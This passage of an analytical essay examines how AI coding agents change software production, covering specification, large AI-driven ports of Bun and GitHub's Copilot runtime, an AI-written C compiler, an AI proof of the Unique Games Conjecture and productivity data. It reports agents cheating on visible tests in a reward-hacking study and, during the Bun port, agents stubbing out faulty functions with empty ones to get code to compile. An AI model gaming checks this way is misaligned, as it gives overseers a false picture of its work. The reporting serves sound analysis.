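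The wording of the task also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Anyone who lets agents work from tests alone therefore needs either a model that rarely cheats or a check on the result that the agents cannot see.

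### Specifications as the source of the program

In specification-driven development, people change a program by editing its specification and having an AI system regenerate the code. *The Specification Paradox* compares this with formal methods, an older approach in which programmers state requirements in a mathematical language, then derive the program from them or prove that it meets them. AI systems accept ordinary English, which is far easier to write but allows more than one reading. Suppose an agent takes "a day before" to mean any time on the previous date, when the clinic meant 24 hours. If the agent writes the code, tests and documentation from the same misreading, they will agree with one another.

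A formal specification removes that kind of ambiguity. The clinic's specification might require the program to send exactly one text 24 hours before every uncancelled appointment whose patient has not opted out. An AI system can draft such a specification from an English request, then write the program and a proof that the program satisfies it. A proof checker, a small conventional program, can verify the proof. This gives much stronger assurance than tests because the proof covers every possible input, so the AI system can't pass by handling only the tested cases.

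The remaining risk is that an AI system writes a formal statement that is true to the request but too weak. "No patient who has opted out receives a text" sounds sensible, but a program that never sends any texts satisfies it. As Brooks pointed out, verification shows only that a program meets its specification. Shaw argues that developers should establish that each component is correct and that the system conforms to its specification, and proofs can help with both. They should also establish that the specification faithfully expresses the requirement and that the finished system suits its purpose in the world. Shaw considers matching the specification to the requirement particularly hard, because it takes an understanding of both the users' world and the machine.

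AI may help people with this check, for example by turning the formal statement back into cases they can recognise. If the clinic's manager is told that a patient who books at nine for an eleven o'clock appointment the same morning will get no reminder, the manager can say whether that is acceptable without reading any logic. Agents could also review specifications for mistakes, which the benchmark *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests directly. But somebody still has to recognise when a case is wrong, and a user who has not yet decided what they want may not be able to.

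### Wishes that have not formed, and people who disagree

Asking works badly when the user has no answer yet. The manager who has to choose between a text 24 hours ahead and one 48 hours ahead may just guess. A quick prototype is more useful because people can react to a working program more easily than to a question. With AI coding, developers can quickly build several versions and throw most of them away. The clinic could even send each reminder to half its patients and count the missed appointments, but that test would still take a month, however quickly the software was written.

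The benchmarks described above can't measure this kind of help, because their correct answers are fixed before the agent begins. Li and colleagues list changing requirements as a topic for future work. A suitable test would need to show several versions to real users, who may change their minds, and judge success by whether they were still satisfied some weeks later.

Working out what software should do is harder still when people disagree. Shaw retells a case from the philosopher Donald Schön about malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, where eight kinds of expert offered eight solutions. Nutritionists looked for the best diet from the foods available, agronomists wanted to grow more protein, public health specialists wanted cleaner water because intestinal parasites kept well-fed children malnourished, and others wanted to redistribute land. They disagreed about what the problem was, so more detail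 from any one of them would not have produced an agreed specification.

An AI system could help with such a dispute by interviewing everybody, finding where their wishes conflict, and working out what each option would cost. Prototypes can help too, since some disagreements disappear once people see what they would get. If the doctors and the patients still disagree about naming the department, somebody with the authority has to decide. The clinic could delegate that decision to an AI system, but the patients would have the same reasons to object as if a manager had made it. About a fifth of the obstacles in *HiL-Bench* are contradictory statements, but each contradiction has a single correct resolution that the simulated person will supply, so none of them is a disagreement between people.

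### Who does the specifying

Several papers conclude that people will keep setting the requirements for software. *The Specification Paradox* argues that the better AI gets at generating software, the more the result depends on good specifications written by humans. It says language models do not negotiate requirements on their own, infer an organisation's unstated goals or resolve conflicting intentions. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* predicts that people will state the outcomes, constraints and evidence they want, while agents write, test and repair the code. It bases this on published research and public statements by prominent researchers and developers, so it is better evidence of what experts expect than of what agents can do.

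There is a good case that models already do much of this work. GPT-6 Astra produced the list of requirements for *SWE-Clar* by reading long conversations and identifying what the client needed, including needs the client had only implied, and it helped write the tests. Two people with industry experience cross-checked the results, but the model did a large part of what a company would pay a business analyst to do. The agents being tested then found out most of what they needed by asking. When an agent asks questions its client had not thought of, it is doing part of the essential work, and the client only has to answer.

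The two positions are partly about different things, since people can still decide what they want and have the final say while spending far fewer hours on specification. The claim that people must write specifications is already too strong when the missing information is facts that nobody mentioned. It is more plausible when people disagree, because the hard part is then getting them to accept a decision.

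None of these studies measures how many human hours AI saves on specification, since the clients in the main experiments are AI models. The saving will depend on how those hours are divided among the different difficulties. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying a program used to take 20 hours, with ten spent collecting facts, six working out what the users wanted and four settling disagreements. If questions and inference cut the ten hours to two, and prototypes cut the six to three, the total would fall to nine hours, making specification about 2.2 times as fast. Settling disagreements would still take four hours, so its share of the work would rise from a fifth to nearly half.

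## Large programs and proofs produced mostly by AI

In 2026 several engineers reported that AI agents had done in days or months what would have taken a team a year or more. Most of these projects began with an older program, a test suite or a published standard that served as a nearly complete specification. The projects are therefore good evidence about how much accidental work AI can remove, but weak evidence about whether AI can decide what to build.

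### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun sometimes crashed or leaked memory because its code released something too early, twice or not at all. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler rejects some of them and it can release memory automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents took 11 days in May 2026 to port all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust, that is, to rewrite them in Rust without changing what Bun does.

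Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out when the program could safely release each piece of data. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, and two others looked for mistakes. Later, agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with 64 agents working at once. They then worked on the code until all of Bun's existing tests passed on six platforms.

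Sumner spent most of this time reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. At one point, the agents were replacing faulty functions with empty ones to get the code to compile. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 230 working days a year, that is 690 days of work, compared with 11 for Sumner, so the productivity gain was about 60-fold. This estimate is probably too high, because reviews and repairs continued after the 11 days. If that work occupied one engineer for the roughly 40 further working days before Sumner's article appeared in July, the gain would be about 14-fold.

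By then the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, Bun's "assert" check always runs the code inside it. The Rust check that the agents chose drops this code from finished builds, so Bun stopped keeping track of some files that it needed to reload. The port also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

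Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, has used the port in Claude Code since June. Other users waited longer for a finished version. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that by July 27 Bun had gone 11 weeks without an official release. Open pull requests from Bun's bot had also risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. These findings suggest that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them, though they are not necessarily signs of defects.

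### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub ported the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the port involved more than 800,000 lines of code and took about 14.5 weeks. Coding agents wrote most of the code, for roughly $120,000. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but colleagues connected it to other software and reviewed the code.

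GitHub replaced its program piece by piece, whereas Sumner replaced Bun all at once. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, reports that the port took 128 pull requests and the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. GitHub kept releasing new versions during the port, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

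If those pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović notes that no human read all of it, so GitHub relied heavily on the tests. Downie doesn't say how many defects there were, so it is hard to compare this port's quality with Bun's. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran at least three times as fast as the old one.

Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, estimates that the rewrite would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents. GitHub would probably not have done it, since Toub describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Sumner likewise writes that the realistic alternative for Bun was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever. Both projects illustrate Luu's point that better tools change which tasks people attempt. The benefit to GitHub is therefore the value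 of a faster runtime, which may be much less than a team's salaries for a year or two.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a third project, in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no old source code to translate and no internet access. Their compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust, could compile a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

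Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked AI agents to write a compiler compatible with GCC, a widely used compiler. Carlini chose a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and feedback the agents received, because agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If Linux failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agents could narrow it down further. Each agent could work on a different selection.

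The compiler had serious limitations:

- Its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's did with every optimisation switched off.
- It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable.
- New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the problems without full success.

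Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and much stronger models have appeared since, so these limits are probably out of date.

Carlini's agents did more design than the agents on the two ports. They had to choose data structures and divide the compiler into parts, and one agent was assigned to criticise the overall design and restructure the code. But compilers are among the best-documented kinds of program, and the models had presumably learned from many of them. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, he was generally impressed but concluded that AI coding automates implementation and so makes design more important.

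| Project | What served as the specification | Size | Time | AI cost | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | The Zig program and its tests | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | $165,000 | One engineer |
| Copilot runtime | The TypeScript program and its tests | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | One main engineer, with help from colleagues |
| C compiler | The C language, test suites and GCC | 100,000 lines of Rust | Two weeks | $20,000 | One researcher |

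### Why ports can go so fast

A port is almost entirely accidental work in Brooks's sense, because the program's concepts stay the same. If the clinic had its reminder program ported to Rust, the new version would still send texts 24 hours before an appointment. If one opt-out stopped the reminders for all three of a mother's children in the old program, it would do so in the new one. The developers would treat any difference in behavior as a bug in the port, even if patients preferred it.

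Bun's agents copied at least one mistake in this way. The Zig code miscounted the entries in a list, which was harmless as long as the list had plenty of room. The agents copied the error and also left the list at a much smaller size that was meant to be temporary. Large projects then reached the faulty entry, and Bun crashed.

Amdahl's law suggests that little essential work was left. A 60-fold speedup is possible only if the work that AI did not speed up originally took at most about 1.7 percent of the time. For a 14-fold speedup, that share can be at most about 7 percent. If specification and design take half the time on a job, the speedup cannot exceed 2-fold unless AI speeds up that half too.

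The ports did include some design. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the Zig code. Agents decided when to free each piece of memory and how to divide the program into about 100 parts without circular dependencies. These decisions were about preserving the program's behaviour, so nobody had to ask what users wanted.

Other projects used tests or an old program's output in the same way. A developer of the web browser Ladybird, quoted in Willison (2026), used Claude Code and Codex to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines, in two weeks. The developer decided what to port and in what order, steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and required the new code's output to match the old code's exactly. Scott Chacon had agents build a new version of Git, the most widely used version control system, using its existing suite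 of more than 42,000 tests.

Agents can do this only when good tests or a trusted older program exist. Sumner's agents could check their work against more than 60,000 tests. People had written those tests over several years as they learned what Bun's users needed, and the 11 days do not include that time.

### A new product

A team at OpenAI used Codex to build an internal product that had no predecessor. The team started with three engineers and later grew to seven. After five months, the agents and engineers had merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the project had around a million lines, including documentation and internal tools. Hundreds of people at the company had used the product, some every day.

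The Bun port added about a million lines in 11 days, so the new product grew roughly 14 times more slowly, with more engineers. One likely reason is that the new product's engineers had to decide what to build and had no old program to check it against. The OpenAI team also used older models, and the Bun port ran up to 64 agents at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from specification. Daily use is some evidence that the product was worth building, but it would be better evidence if the users hadn't worked for the company that made it.

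A successful new product can become the specification for a later port. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft built Copilot Cowork as a new product, then moved the software that runs it from Python to Rust while people were using it.

### Failures and later costs

Companies have little reason to write about ports they abandoned. If only one in five attempts at a port like Bun's succeeded, and each attempt cost $165,000, a successful port would cost $825,000 on average, but readers would see only the $165,000. Nobody knows the real success rate. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five companies or projects that have recently announced or finished large rewrites, but such a list cannot include attempts that nobody announced.

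The people reporting these projects also had an interest in their success. Sumner and Carlini work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Toub was writing on the blog of GitHub, which sells Copilot. Sumner and Toub estimated how long people would have taken. They know the software very well, but no second team did the same work by hand for comparison. The cases show that agents can complete projects of this size, but the speedups are much less certain.

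All the reports also appeared within months of the work, before the code had needed most of its maintenance. Bun's team expects to find the new code familiar because it closely follows the old, but the compiler's code follows no earlier program. Carlini, who used to test software for security weaknesses, worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

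If AI could only express existing ideas, it should fail at problems that need a new one, even when they are stated precisely. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a computer can check a formal proof regardless of where the idea came from.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables, each with k possible values, and constraints on pairs of them. Each constraint matches every value of one variable with exactly one value of the other. For example, the variables might be clocks with k hours, and one constraint might require the second clock to be three hours ahead of the first.

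If it is possible to satisfy every constraint, finding the solution is easy. One sets the first clock, works out the others from it, and tries again with a different hour if something doesn't fit. This method breaks down once even a few of the constraints are wrong. The conjecture states that for any small numbers ε and δ above zero, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish between two kinds of game:

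- games in which some setting satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints
- games in which no setting satisfies more than a fraction δ

When ε and δ are both 0.01, the task is to tell a game that is 99 percent solvable from one that is at most 1 percent solvable. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving one. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is NP-hard.

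To prove a result like this, mathematicians usually translate a problem they already know is hard into the new one. They often replace each unknown in the old problem with a long string of symbols, called a codeword, and design a test that reads only a few symbols at a time. Codewords must nearly always pass the test, even with a little noise, and strings that encode nothing must often fail it. Choosing how to encode the unknowns is much like choosing a data structure for a program, which Brooks counted as essential work in 1986.

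Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the evening of its release. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, different from the two codes familiar from earlier work. These were first impressions, but since an expert did not recognise the central construction, the model probably had not just copied it from the literature.

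Human experts working on a closely related problem also needed a new code. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students used a new code to prove a weaker result, after Minzer had worked on such problems for seven years. They heard that OpenAI might be about to publish, so they released their 95-page paper in September, before they had finished polishing it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls their result a milestone in its own right.

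The model did worse at explaining its proof. Moshkovitz found the paper unreadable without AI help, with irrelevant citations and key claims scattered throughout, and had to ask another OpenAI model to work out what the code's test was supposed to guarantee. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the proofs. The model had therefore succeeded at the conceptual work but expressed it badly for people, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a tool that handles only expression.

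OpenAI also released a version of the argument for the proof checker Lean, so people can know that it is correct without understanding it. They need to check only that the formal statement matches Khot's conjecture. Some of the other results had no Lean version, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of those could have problems. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day and corrected 14 more, because of sign errors.

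### Who chooses the goal

The proof is strong evidence against the view that AI cannot do conceptual design. It is weaker evidence about specification, because Khot had given an exact statement of the goal 24 years earlier, while the clinic's manager has no such statement to give an agent.

The model did have to set smaller goals for itself, because a long proof depends on many intermediate claims, and each has to be thought of before it can be proved. OpenAI's collection also contains proofs of the conjecture's main applications that do not rely on the conjecture. It is unclear whether the model or somebody at OpenAI decided to look for those.

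Learning to choose a smaller goal is easier than learning to choose the main one, because the finished proof shows whether the smaller goal helped. The value of Khot's conjecture, by contrast, became clear only over the following years, as other researchers worked out how many problems depended on it. Moshkovitz imagines a future in which mathematicians with vision and creative ideas have AI check and develop those ideas. An AI system might come up with good conjectures too, but it could take people years to find out which ones were worth proving.

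## What AI coding tools change in everyday software production

Ports and proofs are unusual projects, so records of developers' everyday work give a broader picture. These records matter more now that randomised trials of AI tools have become hard to run, and METR plans to use them alongside new experiments. The main finding so far is that AI agents increase the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. If essential complexity causes this gap, it will last until AI gets better at specification and design. The gap could close sooner if the cause is slow review, or turn out to be smaller than it looks if the cause is poor measurement.

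### Code, commits and releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on Copilot use. They identified when each of more than 100,000 developers first used an AI tool and measured how the developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks.

A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the gain, because people often try a new tool when they are about to be busy. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools but had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier (for some tools, in the same week). They chose the developer whose number of commits, or saved sets of changes, over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it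 privately.

The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of each developer's earlier output.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

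Commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent when supervised agents are added, and 180 percent with all three generations of tools, while releases rise by only about 30 percent. These totals add together estimates for different groups of people, one that adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others that adopted agents in 2025.

Each figure is an average of individual percentage changes, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise only 11 percent. The busiest developers did gain much less. With supervised agents, commits rose 12 percent among the tenth of developers who had previously made the most commits, and releases did not rise among the tenth who had previously released the most. Total output has therefore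 probably grown by less than the averages.

The researchers repeated the analysis for two non-AI tools to test whether busy periods explain the results. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, raised commits by 23 percent and releases by 12 percent. If Docker's whole effect came from people adopting it at busy times, the same bias could account for more than half of the 20 percent gain in releases from supervised agents. Docker probably does help developers, so the bias should be smaller than that.

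For autocomplete, the estimate of 11 percent more pull requests is well below the 26 percent found in randomised trials at three companies, but within the trials' margin of error. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a much smaller effect. It used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in commits by about 160,000 developers. It attributes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States to AI and estimates that this use of AI raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent. That figure appears to reflect typical AI use among all developers, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured people who had deliberately adopted a tool.

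The GitHub data cover only public projects, so they leave out most software that companies write for themselves. They also include only people who adopted a tool by December 2025. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Current agents may therefore have larger effects.

### More apps but no more use

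If AI helps people finish more software, more of it should reach app stores. Demirer and colleagues found that 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps appeared each month before early 2025, compared with about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps ended in early 2025, and the number recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

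Total use of new apps did not grow in the three stores where the researchers could track it. They added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and these totals were flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

The researchers conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users. There is some room for doubt, because a smaller share of many more apps can still be a larger number. If new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number reaching ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may therefore have switched to apps that suit them better without using more apps in total. The extra apps may also be worse, or people may not find them, since people's time and attention don't grow with the number of apps. Software that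 a company builds for its own staff doesn't have to compete for attention in this way.

### Why more code can add so little

Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each stage after the first, a developer combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing code or deciding how the pieces fit together. AI can make that effort more effective, or it can produce the output itself and leave the developer to review it.

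The value of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, plentiful code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, and at any value below 1, extra code soon stops helping.

A simplified case with a single stage illustrates what 0.25 means. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort that goes into everything after writing it, and Y the output, with all three starting at 1:

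Y = (0.5·X⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI produces eight times as much code and human effort stays at 1, then

Y = (0.5/512 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Unlimited code removes the first term completely, but that term was already tiny, so the output is still about 1.26.

| Code (X) | Output if H = 1 | Output if H = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
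| 2 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 2.51 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.52 |

Once code is plentiful, doubling human effort, or making it twice as effective, doubles output. AI also frees up time for that effort. If writing code used to take half of a developer's day and now takes none, the developer can spend twice as long on the rest of the work, and output rises to 2.52 instead of 1.26. The limit of 1.26 applies only if the developer doesn't spend the freed time on that work.

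This single stage is an illustration, not the researchers' full model. Theirs has five such steps, and each gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75. If AI supplied unlimited code and helped with nothing else, the full model would predict an increase in releases of only

(1 − 0.75⁵)^(−1/3) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

Autocomplete already had a measured gain of 10 percent. Supervised agents had a gain of 20 percent, which suggests that they helped with more than writing code. The researchers reach the same conclusion because the numbers of files, commits and pull requests all rose more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

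The elasticity estimate of 0.25 is rough. The researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit five autocomplete results, assumed that neither varies by stage, and call the evidence suggestive. Gains also shrink among Docker users, from 183 percent more lines to 12 percent more releases, although Docker does not write code. Part of the decline may therefore come from how these counts behave whenever developers become more active, in which case the true elasticity could be higher. The estimate also assumes that people still have to do work at the later stages, so it sets no limit on an AI system that could do that work itself.

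### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the gap differently in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They divide software work into deciding what to build (specification and planning), executing the decision (design and implementation), and delivering a result that someone is accountable for (testing, integration and maintenance). They argue that AI has greatly compressed execution but left the other two largely unchanged, because both require people who understand the code, the business and its surroundings.

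Since execution includes design, AI has on this account already taken over part of what Brooks considered essential in 1986.

Narayanan and Kapoor support their account partly with employment data. New York asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, and its layoffs affected 46 of about 25,000 workers. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. These figures suggest that companies still need engineers, but they don't show which part of the work they need them for.

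Studies of how developers spend their time give more direct evidence. In *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft and cite earlier studies in which coding took from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. Much of that range comes from different definitions of coding. In *Time Warp* (2025), a later Microsoft survey, developers reported spending about 12 percent of their week on meetings and communication, 11 percent on coding, 9 percent on debugging, 6 percent on designing new systems and 5 percent on reviewing code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put coding at 16 percent, and another study that put it above 60 percent because the researchers included debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

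By Amdahl's law, a tool that eliminated coding time would make the whole job 1.1 times as fast if coding takes 11 percent of the time, and 2.6 times as fast if it takes 61 percent. The limit would be higher for a tool that also helps developers understand existing code. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes one study in which understanding code took 70 percent of developers' time and editing it took 5 percent, and another in which understanding took 58 percent. Agents can explain code, but developers also have to understand the code that agents write, so it isn't clear whether developers will spend less time understanding code.

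Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that deciding and delivering will resist automation however capable AI becomes. They reason that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any of them a competitive advantage, so people move on to harder ones. That may be a good argument about employment, but it has little bearing on how fast software gets built. If AI settled the clinic's questions about opt-outs and shared phones, the reminder program would be ready sooner, even if the developers used the saved time for something more ambitious. They also assume that people will stay better than AI at the harder decisions, which depends on how capable AI becomes.

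Their argument about delivery is that teams have to answer for what they release, and today's AI is too unreliable for them to skip checking its work. They add that even if AI became reliable, society could still choose to hold people accountable through law and shared norms. But accountability does not determine how much time people spend checking. The clinic's manager was responsible for what the receptionist said on the telephone without listening to every call. Laws could require people to review every change, but that would be a political choice, and some countries or companies might choose differently.

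### What developers do with agents' code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers gave instructions, rejected results and decided what to keep. They had to opt in to a logging tool, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

The developers' most common specific request was for help understanding existing code or behaviour (18 percent of prompts, compared with 12 percent for creating new code). In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. That low rate is consistent with the tests in which agents seldom noticed that they were missing information. Developers seem to specify much of what they want by correcting the agent's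 work, although some of their complaints were about ordinary bugs.

About 59 percent of the code that agents produced ended up in commits. Uncommitted code can still be useful as a prototype. It can't explain the gap between code and releases, because Demirer and colleagues counted only committed code.

Code quality could explain some of the gap. In 41 percent of sessions, agents wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in these commits, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when both contributed. The sessions weren't randomly assigned, and people who vibe code may have less experience or choose it for less important projects. But the problems still take time to fix, and any that remain at release may need fixing later.

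### The arithmetic of maintenance

Faster coding today can mean more maintenance for years. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, James Shore starts by assuming that every month of coding creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in each year after that. Maintenance here means fixing bugs, cleaning up code and updating third-party components, not adding features. On these assumptions, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years.

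Ten days of maintenance a year for each month's work is about 0.83 days a month. If AI doubles a month's output and each piece of code takes twice as long to maintain, that month's work needs 2 × 2 × 0.83 ≈ 3.3 days of maintenance a month. If each piece takes as long as before, it needs 1.7 days. Maintenance stays at 0.83 days only if each piece takes half as long. In Shore's spreadsheet, a team that starts using AI after three years loses its gain within five months if the code is twice as hard to maintain, and within 19 months if it is as hard as before.

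The starting numbers are Shore's guess at what a group of developers might say, though they match the slowdowns Shore saw as a consultant to start-ups. The spreadsheet also measures productivity as the share of time left for new features. A team that doubled its output for a year and then slowed may still have built more in total.

More importantly, AI can do maintenance too. If it doubled the speed of maintenance as well as coding, the 1.7 days would fall back to 0.83 even if the code were no easier to maintain. Shore acknowledges this possibility. In *Just aim the cannon correctly*, Justin Duke reports that the newsletter company Buttondown has had good results from using agents mainly to remove dependencies, diagnose problems and speed up routine work. Duke thinks the danger is adding features merely because they have become quick to build. If a feature takes an afternoon instead of a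 week, teams think less carefully about whether they need it, and they still have to maintain it.

### Why releases have grown so little

Wordier code probably explains part of the gap. With supervised agents, lines of code rose 741 percent while commits roughly doubled, so a typical commit became about four times as large. Demirer and colleagues accept that wordier code may inflate the counts of lines and files, but point out that it can't inflate pull requests or releases. Comparing the 65 percent increase in pull requests with the 20 percent increase in releases is therefore more informative than starting from the increase in code.

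Slow review could explain much of this smaller gap, but not the earlier drop from commits to pull requests, because the study counts pull requests when developers submit them, before anyone else reviews them. The Bun port's long wait for an official release shows that checking can delay software even when almost nothing is left to specify.

Essential complexity would produce the same pattern, since developers who write code faster still have to decide what belongs in the next version. The corrections in SWE-chat and the small share of time spent coding both fit this explanation. But the GitHub data do not distinguish hours spent on specification from hours spent on review, and both count as human effort in the production model.

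Releases may also be catching up slowly. The effect on them grew gradually after adoption, and the study's main estimates cover only the fifth to seventh months.

Releases are a poor measure of finished work. For each week, the study counts how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release, so two releases of the same project in one week count once, and a release with 30 new features counts the same as one with a single fix. A team that releases on a fixed schedule would show no gain even if it built much more. The estimate also leaves out developers who had published no releases beforehand, and they account for almost nine-tenths of agent adoptions. The rise in new Apple apps was much larger than 30 percent, so AI may have helped people start new products more than update existing ones.

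These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What later data would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Essential complexity | Releases rise most in projects that already have clear specifications, or when AI gets better at specification and design |
| Slow review | Pull requests wait longer, and releases rise in projects that change how they review, even with the same models |
| Low-quality code | Developers reverse or repair more changes soon after making them |
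| Delay | Releases keep rising with time since adoption |
| Poor measure | Each release contains more new features, or teams update online services more often |

Better models will complicate the test for delay, because releases could rise over time either from a delayed effect of agents or from improvements in the models. Comparing people who adopted agents in 2025 with people who adopted them in 2026, on the same date, would largely solve this, since both groups would have access to the same models. Finding out whether review or specification limits releases probably requires an experiment. Researchers could randomly give some projects an AI reviewer, others a list of fully specified tasks, and others both. If the reviewer alone raised releases without increasing defects, review was limiting them. If only the projects with specified tasks released more, the limit was how quickly developers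 decided what to build.

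## How much of AI research is already automated

Public records of software projects show how much code developers produce, but rarely which parts of the work AI did. AI companies can see more of their own research, including what their staff ask agents to do and whether the agents succeed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on this. The figures suggest that agents do much of the coding and can run experiments towards a fixed goal, while people still choose most of the goals.

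### What AI researchers do

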